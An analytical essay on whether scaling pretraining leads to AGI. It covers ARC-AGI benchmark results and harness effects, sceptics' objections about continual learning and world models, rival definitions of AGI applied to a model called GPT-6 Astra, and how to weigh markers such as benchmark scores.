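François Chollet, who designed the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle tests, argues that a model can do well on most tests because it has trained on similar problems. He prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. In his view, a base model only recalls and blends patterns from its training data, so it should fail at unfamiliar tasks, even easy ones. More pretraining would give it more patterns but not the ability to work out a new rule.

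His ARC-AGI-1 test (2019) consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. A test taker might see three pairs of grids, in which the second grid copies the first but fills every closed outline with yellow, and must then draw the second grid for a new pair. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle.

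In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet wrote that GPT-3 scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Four years of better pretraining had barely raised the score. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's cost limit, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. Chollet wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

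*ARC-AGI-3* reports that base models on their own still did poorly in March 2026 on puzzles that take a person half a minute. Chollet was therefore right about pretraining by itself, and the strict claim that it is sufficient fails on these puzzles. The looser claim, which allows further training, survives because developers solved the test by teaching pretrained models to reason.

The foundation suspects that some reasoning models had also been trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and then train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of these, few test puzzles are really new to the model. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, though the prompt gave no colour code and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The model had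 clearly been trained on the format, but we can't tell how much of its score depended on that.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of short games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, and the rules of the private games overlap little with those of the public ones. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was half as long as two separate programs.

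The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful human player used, and a is the number the AI used. The score caps the credit an AI can get for using fewer actions than people. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. At release, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

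### Memory from outside the model

Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the private games in one setup and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes a model inputs, tools and memory during a test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes in its visible replies but discards its private reasoning after every move. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long.

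OpenAI had already complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how the foundation's harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the model had access to at most about the last 40 frames.

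| Model | What the harness kept | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Visible notes | Private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Visible notes | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Notes and reasoning | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Visible notes | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes and reasoning | Private | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. Even without stored reasoning, Astra did better on the private games than Sol did with stored reasoning on the easier public ones. So stored reasoning explains only part of the improvement, and the rest came from a better model.

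For Astra alone, though, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, even with reasoning off. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort but 35.2 percent with reasoning off. A likely explanation is that a model without private reasoning writes its reasoning in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

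Some harnesses do contain the solution. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, and one of these raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. That kind of help doesn't transfer, because people supplied the strategy. The Provider Adapter supplies no strategy and only stores what the model has worked out. The technology site The Decoder reported that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that OpenAI did not develop for the test and offers to all its customers.

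ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should manage with the notes it chooses to keep. But a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and few people would take that as evidence of poor reasoning. The Astra result suggests that a simple store of past reasoning can fix what looked like a lack of intelligence. It also means the ability depends on both the model and the harness, so testing either one alone can mislead.

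When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games, so Astra's 62.7 percent on the harder private ones probably beat the average person.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the system around the model matters much more than this, and that AGI will need several specialised agents working together. They reason that a single model has to minimise its average error over all tasks. Suppose a model has one parameter, and one task is best served by the value 0 and another by the value 2. The compromise is 1, which is wrong for both, whereas two specialists could each be right. They prove a more general version, but it assumes that the tasks need conflicting parameters, and a large network can often identify the task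 from the input and behave accordingly. Their estimate of the benefit also assumes almost perfect assignment of tasks to agents.

Astra solved unfamiliar games, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored no higher than Sol on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and that it did worse on customer support and scientific programming. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how many similar games were in Astra's training. Astra's success at them is still strong evidence against the claim that language models can't work out new rules.

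### Learning from few examples

A child learns to talk from far less language than a model needs. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized datasets, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. A training run of 18 trillion tokens uses more than 100,000 times as much. Critics argue that any method this inefficient will fail at the many skills for which little data exists, and that adding data for other skills won't help.

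The usual reply is that pretraining happens only once and is comparable to evolution and childhood together, so the fair comparison with people is how quickly the finished model learns something new. Since GPT-3, models have learned simple tasks from a few examples in the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 measures this kind of learning over a longer period. With its reasoning stored and its effort at maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the benchmark to keep separating people from AI, and thought that even an AI that solved a game might need substantially more exploration than a person.

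Astra's score doesn't count the large amount of reasoning the model did to achieve it. That run cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or $315 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. The price matters to an employer, but prices fall. The model learned from little experience by doing a lot of calculation on it, so it is hard to say that it can't learn from few examples.

Learning that changes a model's parameters is usually much less efficient. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, small Transformers gained little from 20 examples of a new task unless they had practised a closely related one. Test-time training, in which a system briefly trains the model further while taking the test, is a partial exception. It raised the best ARC-AGI-1 competition score to 53.5 percent in 2024. So the critics' argument is stronger for lasting learning than for learning within a session,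 where it has lost much of its force.

### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay on why he did not expect AGI soon, Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they improve with practice. A new employee may be little help for months, but learns the firm's preferences and notices their own mistakes. A language model starts each session with the abilities it had at release. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next beginner. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

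Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), makes a deeper objection. He told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns to imitate what people say, while an animal learns from what happens when it acts. He thinks a system that learned continually from its own experience would need no separate training phase, and that no amount of scaling will turn a language model into such a system. RL partly answers this objection by letting models learn from their own attempts, but it takes place before release and on tasks the developer chose.

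Dario Amodei replied to Patel that lasting learning may not be necessary. A model can take in about a million tokens at once, as much as a person might read in days or weeks, and can adapt to a job from that. This works well for facts and preferences that someone can write down, but it is less convincing for a job that lasts months. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second fills a million-token context in under six hours. After that it has to rely on summaries, and it loses any details they omit, including ones that turn out to matter later.

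Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle this, because people can finish most of the games within minutes and each game starts afresh. When the stored history is deleted, the model is exactly what it was before. Live Science also reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor at reasoning over large documents, a skill that a long job would require.

Developers could in principle keep training a model while it works, but training a network on a narrow set of new material tends to damage what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. A single workplace also produces few clear successes and failures to learn from. Companies instead collect experience and use it to train the next model. Unlike human learning, this method can pass a lesson from one job to every copy of the model, but it takes months and leaves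 out whatever customers keep private.

This gap is the hardest for defenders of premise 5 to answer, because under the recipe the model's training ends before the job begins. Better notes and longer contexts might make up for that. To find out, an employer could give the same model a job for six months and compare its work in the first and last months. If it improved as much as a good employee does, that would show that the gap doesn't matter in practice.

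### Modelling the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that text contains too little of what people know about the world. To act sensibly, a system has to predict what its actions will do, and LeCun thinks it must learn this largely from video and other sensory data. He thinks most details of a scene, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable, so he wants models that predict its important features in a more abstract form. He regards scaling up language models as the wrong approach.

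In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, produced in collaboration with Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that we still don't have level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while self-driving companies have billions of hours of data.

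One commenter replied, fairly, that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 100,000 hours of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. But a billion hours of driving data is still 10,000 times as much, and almost none of the teenager's hours were spent at the wheel. Earlier experience therefore explains why 20 hours of practice is enough for a person, but not why a billion hours of data isn't enough for a car.

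The objection also supports part of LeCun's view, since he has long said that children learn how the world works by watching it. If the car falls short because it lacks those years of watching, it might need only the right kind of data, which developers could add to the existing recipe, or a method that can learn from such data, and the driving comparison doesn't show which.

Another commenter told LeCun that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. A taxi service that works only in certain cities falls short of level 5, but it could still replace many drivers. Robots have made similar progress in limited settings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. Failing one time in 25 on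 a single task is still far from LeCun's other standard, which is to do a new physical task without training, as an eight-year-old can.

Astra's play counts against one strong form of the argument, that a language model can't learn how a world responds to its actions. It wrote down rules for each game in its own shorthand, including the positions of objects and the effects of each control. When it could run code in another research group's harness, it wrote a program for a maze game that modelled the guards' patrols, and another that compared its predictions with the results. However, these worlds are simple and stand still until the player moves, whereas a child carrying a full glass across a room has to keep adjusting without a pause.

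### What researchers expect, and how the sceptics have done

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question was only about the method, though the result is often quoted as if most experts thought AGI was far off. Someone who expected AGI within five years from scaling plus one new idea could have given the same answer. It is also unclear whether respondents counted RL and long reasoning as current approaches, and they answered before the results of 2026.

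Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review of April 2026, treat the dispute over scaling as one of three disagreements behind AGI forecasts. The others are how fast AI's abilities would grow and how fast society would put them to use. Some of the disagreement comes from how questions are worded. In a 2023 survey they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The review doesn't endorse any forecast. Language models drafted most of it under human direction and checking, so it is better evidence of what the literature contains than of independent expert judgement.

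Sceptics who tied their doubts to a particular test have mostly been wrong. The best score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition was 24 percent in 2025, and the main prize required 85 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed that mark in December 2026, the best with 91.25 percent. Language models also began to solve open mathematical problems, which refuted the claim, still common in 2025, that they never produce a correct new idea.

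The sceptics' claims about lasting learning, physical skill, and base models without reasoning have held up. These claims deserve some credit, since companies had strong reasons to prove them wrong. But the claim about lasting learning has been tested less, because nobody has a standard test for six months of learning on the job.

### Whether current systems could invent what is missing

Someone can accept that all four gaps exist and still expect AGI soon. On this view, current systems need only be good enough at AI research to help invent whatever is missing. Scaling up pretraining would then not be enough for AGI by itself, but it would have produced systems that help find the rest.

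The history of reasoning models makes it easier to believe that AI systems could find a way to add continual learning. Chain of thought was a simple idea that existing models could already use. If continual learning needs an idea about as simple, AI systems that try thousands of ideas might well find it. But people, not AI systems, found chain of thought, and the next idea may be much harder to find.

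AI's best research results so far are in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. Parts of AI research also have clear measures of success. A program can train a small model with a new method and measure the loss within hours, so AI systems may become very good at improving pretraining. But to learn whether a new method lets a model improve over six months at work, researchers may have to wait six months and then judge the result without an agreed score. AI could therefore greatly speed up improvements to the existing recipe but do much less to fill its gaps, unless researchers find quick tests that predict how well a model will learn over months.

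The foundation wrote in April 2026 that reasoning models "remain bottlenecked by human intelligence" and that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were well out of reach. A system that can't adapt to new problems might never invent a method for doing so, although designers don't generally need the ability they are designing. For example, the people who wrote the first superhuman chess programs could not play at that level themselves. The foundation also made its judgement five months before Astra, which ARC Prize called a step change, and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

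Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That threshold is useful but indirect, because the automated half might be the work that was easy to check. An AI system proposing a new way of learning would be stronger evidence if models that used it kept getting better at their jobs. OpenAI says AI systems helped with its latest models, but that help could be meaningful and still fall well short of this standard.

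## What counts as general intelligence

Whether the training recipe lacks anything depends on the definition of AGI. RAND defines it in terms of economically valuable work, but other definitions are in use, and a system can meet one while failing another.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not exclude physical work, which can affect whether a system qualifies. Suppose 60 percent of an economy's wages go to desk work and the rest to physical work. A system that outperforms people at four fifths of the desk work and none of the physical work covers 48 percent of the total, just short of "most". If we count only desk work, the same system covers 80 percent. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter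 than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, grades systems on both how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. A "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults. A later DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), adopts the "competent" level as its definition of AGI, but describes it as the median performance of today's humans. This is a much lower standard for skills most people never learn, such as translating Finnish, because the median adult can't do them at all.

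*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition, which requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten areas of ability from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results, and makes each area worth 10 percent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

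The theory is older than the dispute about AI, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that someone still had to choose the weights and adapt the tests. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but bases half of its generality score on sensorimotor ability. A system with perfect cognitive ability but no sensorimotor ability would therefore score 50 percent on that measure and 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

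François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this definition, two systems that play a game equally well can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a million practice games and the other needed far fewer. Chollet has also proposed a practical sign of AGI, which is that people can no longer easily devise tasks that are simple for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

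Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets the highest standard of the five by requiring that AGI be able to do any cognitive task a human can. He means the whole range of what human brains have achieved, so no individual could pass this test, because nobody can both compose like Mozart and do physics like Einstein. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd quotes a softer version from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who requires only "nearly all" of these tasks.

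| Definition | Compared with | Autonomy | Reliability | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | People, presumably those who do the work | Required | Implied by "outperform" | Not excluded |
| *Levels of AGI* | Skilled adults, by percentile | Considered separately | Implied by the percentile | Excluded |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Not scored | Partly, as avoiding made-up answers | Excluded |
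| Chollet | Ordinary people, in his tests | Exploring without instructions, in ARC-AGI-3 | Not scored separately | Not tested |
| Hassabis | The full human range | Implied, since people plan and act for themselves | Implied by "any" | Excluded by "cognitive" |

### The definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

A week after OpenAI released Astra, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing. The society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, separated Astra's results from those of other models. The evidence on Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, came from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped to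 formalize and verify it. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society concluded the published evidence does not yet show Astra to be AGI. The society found no comparable tests for some abilities, which leaves open whether Astra has them.

Astra has not been shown to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra goes further toward autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model, since it can fill in forms, build a website or troubleshoot software largely on its own. It scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer and 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks, but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. These scores don't measure whether Astra outperforms the people who do such work. OpenAI's GDPval test compares models with professionals,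 but the company reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

The answer is similar under DeepMind's "competent" level. Genewein and colleagues, whose report already cites the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with AI, write that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, reaches the opposite conclusion, but it describes a competent AGI as working "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could meet that standard with little breadth or autonomy, so the two conclusions are compatible.

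In August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but we can still work out an upper limit for Astra. Its parameters do not change while it works. If that leaves its score for long-term memory storage at zero, it can score at most 90 percent overall, short of the 100 percent the definition requires.

Astra comes closest to passing on Chollet's definition. On nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3, it learned the unfamiliar games with fewer actions than people needed. But Toby Walsh, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, says the test covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency and leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He thinks the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Chollet's practical sign of AGI hasn't appeared either,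 because it is still easy to think of tasks that are simple for people but hard for Astra, such as remembering next month how a particular colleague likes her reports.

One such failure is enough for a system to miss Hassabis's standard. In early 2026, Todd listed several things AI systems couldn't do, including hire and manage a contractor to decorate a bathroom, deal with someone who is trying to cheat them, and finish a Pokémon game as well as a child. Some items may be out of date because the list predates Astra, but it also includes learning that lasts beyond a session. Several of the verdicts therefore depend on this same weakness and on how far strengths elsewhere can make up for it.

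### Perfect in nine areas and useless in one

A system that scores 100 percent in nine of the ten areas and 0 percent in the other averages 90 percent. That average makes it seem that the system has only a little left to learn, even though the 0 percent suggests that it lacks one ability entirely.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averages because they let strengths compensate for weaknesses. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

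M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten areas. At p = 1, M(p) is their ordinary average. Lowering p gives weak areas more influence, and as p falls without limit, M(p) approaches the lowest score. At p = 0, it is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati's summary score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The table shows the results of his method for the example, before and after the weak area improves from 0 to 10 percent.

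| Method | Weak area at 0% | Weak area at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 90% | 91% |
| Fourati's summary | 38% | 77% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 25% | 79% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 53% |
| Weakest area | 0% | 10% |

An improvement that adds one point to the average doubles the summary score. Fourati found the same kind of gap in GPT-5, which he scores at 58 percent by the average and 24 percent by his summary score.

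The middle rows need some caution. The example's true geometric mean is zero because one score is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth, with scores written as fractions, and the 25 percent comes entirely from that choice. A floor of one thousandth would give 50 percent. His reason for penalising gaps is better than his exact numbers. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memory, so a severe weakness in one area holds back the others. We have to test AI systems to find out whether they have the same bottlenecks.

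Hendrycks and colleagues would not call the example AGI, even though they use the average, because an average can reach 100 percent only if every area does. Fourati's objection therefore affects how close a system seems to AGI, but not whether it qualifies. Hassabis would not call the example AGI either. It could count as AGI under *Levels of AGI*, since nine areas out of ten is a wide range, unless the missing area is one of the metacognitive skills the paper specifically includes.

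Under the Charter's definition, whether such a system counts as AGI depends on which area it lacks. A system that can't hear could still outperform people at most paid work, but one that can't store new memories would struggle in any job that takes months to learn. For Chollet, it would matter how much practice the system needed to learn its nine skills, which the ten scores don't measure.

### Whether arrival is an event

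People who agree about what AI can do at each date can still disagree by years about when AGI arrives, because they define it differently. In an invented example, AI passes human level in mathematics in 2025, in programming in 2026, in office administration in 2028, in running long projects in 2031 and in housework in 2036. AGI then arrives in 2028 if the definition requires most of the five, in 2031 if it requires all the mental work, and in 2036 if it also requires physical work.

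A sharp threshold, such as the 100 percent score Hendrycks and colleagues set for AGI, lets everyone agree on when AGI has arrived, which is useful when a commitment depends on it. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Nobody can hold OpenAI to that promise without agreeing on what counts as AGI. But a threshold also exaggerates the importance of the last step, because a system at 99 percent could do almost everything that one at 100 percent could.

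The alternative is to accept that the boundary is vague, as it is between a village and a town. Genewein and colleagues take this view. They start from a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is how well a system π does in an environment μ, which is a world with a goal in it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, but the formula puts all systems on one continuous scale, on which the human level is not a special point. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

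The disputes over Astra arise because people use different scales for general intelligence. Someone who follows Chollet and someone who follows the Charter would still disagree, however precisely they drew the line on either scale. If the only problem were vagueness, people would disagree only about borderline cases.

Todd would rather track separate milestones than argue about the word. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, already has a list of them. It begins with an Automated Coder, which could replace all the software engineers at an AGI project, and continues through a Superhuman AI Researcher to systems that match top experts at virtually every mental task. Todd adds others, such as AI that automates scientific research, or that makes its own chips, solar panels and software. The milestones can arrive in any order, and he thinks AI could automate AI research before it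 can do most other jobs. He gives that about a 25 percent chance before 2029.

Milestones can be vague too. If an AI writes 98 percent of a company's code, whether it has automated the company's coding depends on how much the other 2 percent matters. But a dispute over this is about something people can observe, and they learn more from it than from a dispute over whether the system is "general". Genewein and colleagues likewise think the future may be better described as a series of large changes than as a single change when human-level AI arrives.

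### The case that AGI already exists

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They assume that individual humans have it. We judge this in other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so they think we should judge machines the same way. According to Johnson's report for the University of California, they look for breadth across many domains and real competence within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either.

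Chen and colleagues group their evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at mathematics olympiads. The third is revolutionary discovery. They claim only that current models reach the first two tiers, and point out that few humans reach the third.

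They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body that moves, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They don't think it requires having goals either, since an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

Philosophers replied within days in the comments on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that the article begins by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later calls it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve a body. Will Conner objected that Hawking did have a body, and goals too. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds another shift, from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", as if the two terms had to mean the same thing.

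Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and weaker evidence when we know that engineers built the system to produce it. His example is a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible conversation, which would pass any typed test, though nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this and says that his point is about the concept of intelligence. He is right that behaviour doesn't define intelligence in the ordinary sense. But any system that can actually exist has to produce most of its answers by some general method, so wide competence on new questions remains good evidence of something more than storage. The Charter's definition doesn't depend on this issue, since an employer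 who buys finished work doesn't need to know whether the supplier understands it.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that the case that AGI has arrived rests largely on benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions. I expect this objection to matter most in practice, because solving olympiad problems is weak evidence of the abilities that everyone has but no exam tests.

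 Getting better at a job is one of them.

Chen and colleagues answer that a person with severe amnesia can still reason, joke and solve problems, and most of us would say that this person has general intelligence. One commenter, David Duffy, compares language models to such patients. The comparison supports the claim that intelligence doesn't require lasting memory, but it doesn't support the claim that Astra meets the Charter's definition, because someone who forgets each day's work couldn't do most jobs either.

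Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general, even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do almost anything. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Part of this dispute is about what “AGI” means. According to Todd, DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* classes current systems as “emerging AGI”, the level below “competent”. DeepMind's researchers could therefore accept most of what Agüera y Arcas says about breadth and still deny that human-level AGI exists.

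### Those who reject the concept

Yann LeCun says general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans. He thinks people believe their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. In December 2025 he defended this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them into two groups. A brain with 10^14 connections, each storing a few bits, can represent only a vanishingly small share of those ways.

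Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said a brain can't do everything at once, but given enough time, memory and data, it could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate. LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but nearly all the sortings he counts have no pattern, and nobody would need them. Legg and Hutter's formula gives such tasks almost no weight, because only an enormously long program could describe them. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that humans can do everything than against the claim that they can learn an unusually wide range of useful things.

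Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that developers can increase. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, she wrote that this view is common in AI, whereas many scientists who study people and animals see intelligence as a collection of abilities adapted to a particular body and way of life. If those scientists are right, AI systems could score higher on a capability index without getting closer to anything like a human mind. Her criticism applies less to the Charter, which refers only to work.

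The linguist Emily Bender rejects the term for other reasons. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a mixture of unrelated technologies, and that the idea of measurable general intelligence comes from a tradition of testing with racist and eugenic roots. Bender also holds that language models produce the form of language without meaning anything by it, and that readers supply the meaning. The history of intelligence testing is a good reason to be wary of any single number for intelligence. This concern applies most directly to Hendrycks and colleagues, who borrow from such testing, although their ten scores would still be useful as a checklist if we never added them up. Even if Bender is right that language models mean nothing by what they write, they could still do people's jobs and put them out of work.

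### How the definition changes the answer about pretraining

If Agüera y Arcas is right, pretraining led to AGI years ago. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, and the models mastered it by predicting the next word. Even the strict claim that pretraining is sufficient with nothing after it would then be true. But we could infer little about the future from that, because AGI in this sense could already exist while most jobs went on as before.

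Chen and colleagues' standard requires more, because its expert tier relies on results such as olympiad medals, which models achieved with reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. Under this standard, only the loose version of sufficiency could be true, and it depends on premise 4, that later training mostly draws out what pretraining created. Chollet's definition supports a similar conclusion, since base models alone still did poorly on his easier puzzles, and Astra did best on the harder games when the software kept its reasoning.

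Premise 4 is harder to defend under the Charter's definition because it is weakest on long jobs, which make up much of paid work. If physical work counts, developers also need robots and data to train them. Hassabis's standard adds the rarest human achievements, including new scientific theories, so a recipe could produce a system that meets the Charter's definition but not his.

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on where the system's memory is stored. A model that stops learning at release would score at most 90 percent, however low its loss became. A developer could add permanent notes that the model searches and updates, but Hendrycks and colleagues might consider these a workaround for missing memory, as they do very long context windows. An employer using the Charter's definition would have no reason to object to the notes if the system did its job better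 in the sixth month than in the first.

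## Signs taken to show that AGI is near or here

Many people judge whether AGI is near without settling on a definition. They point to a test score, a revenue figure or a famous theorem. How much such a marker should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier it is with AGI than without it:

odds of AGI after the marker = odds before × P(marker if AGI) / P(marker if not AGI)

Suppose someone gives a system a 10 percent chance of being AGI, and the system then passes a test that an AGI would pass 90 percent of the time. The chance rises to only 14 percent if a system short of AGI would pass 60 percent of the time, but to 63 percent if it would pass 6 percent of the time.

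A good marker meets four conditions:

1. Someone stated it in advance, with a threshold, so that nobody can choose it afterwards to fit the news.
2. Outsiders can measure it.
3. Developers can't easily train for it directly.
4. It bears on a definition of AGI, so that passing it makes that definition more likely to hold.

### Benchmark scores

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematical problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised set of 43, missing one problem. The Chinese outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

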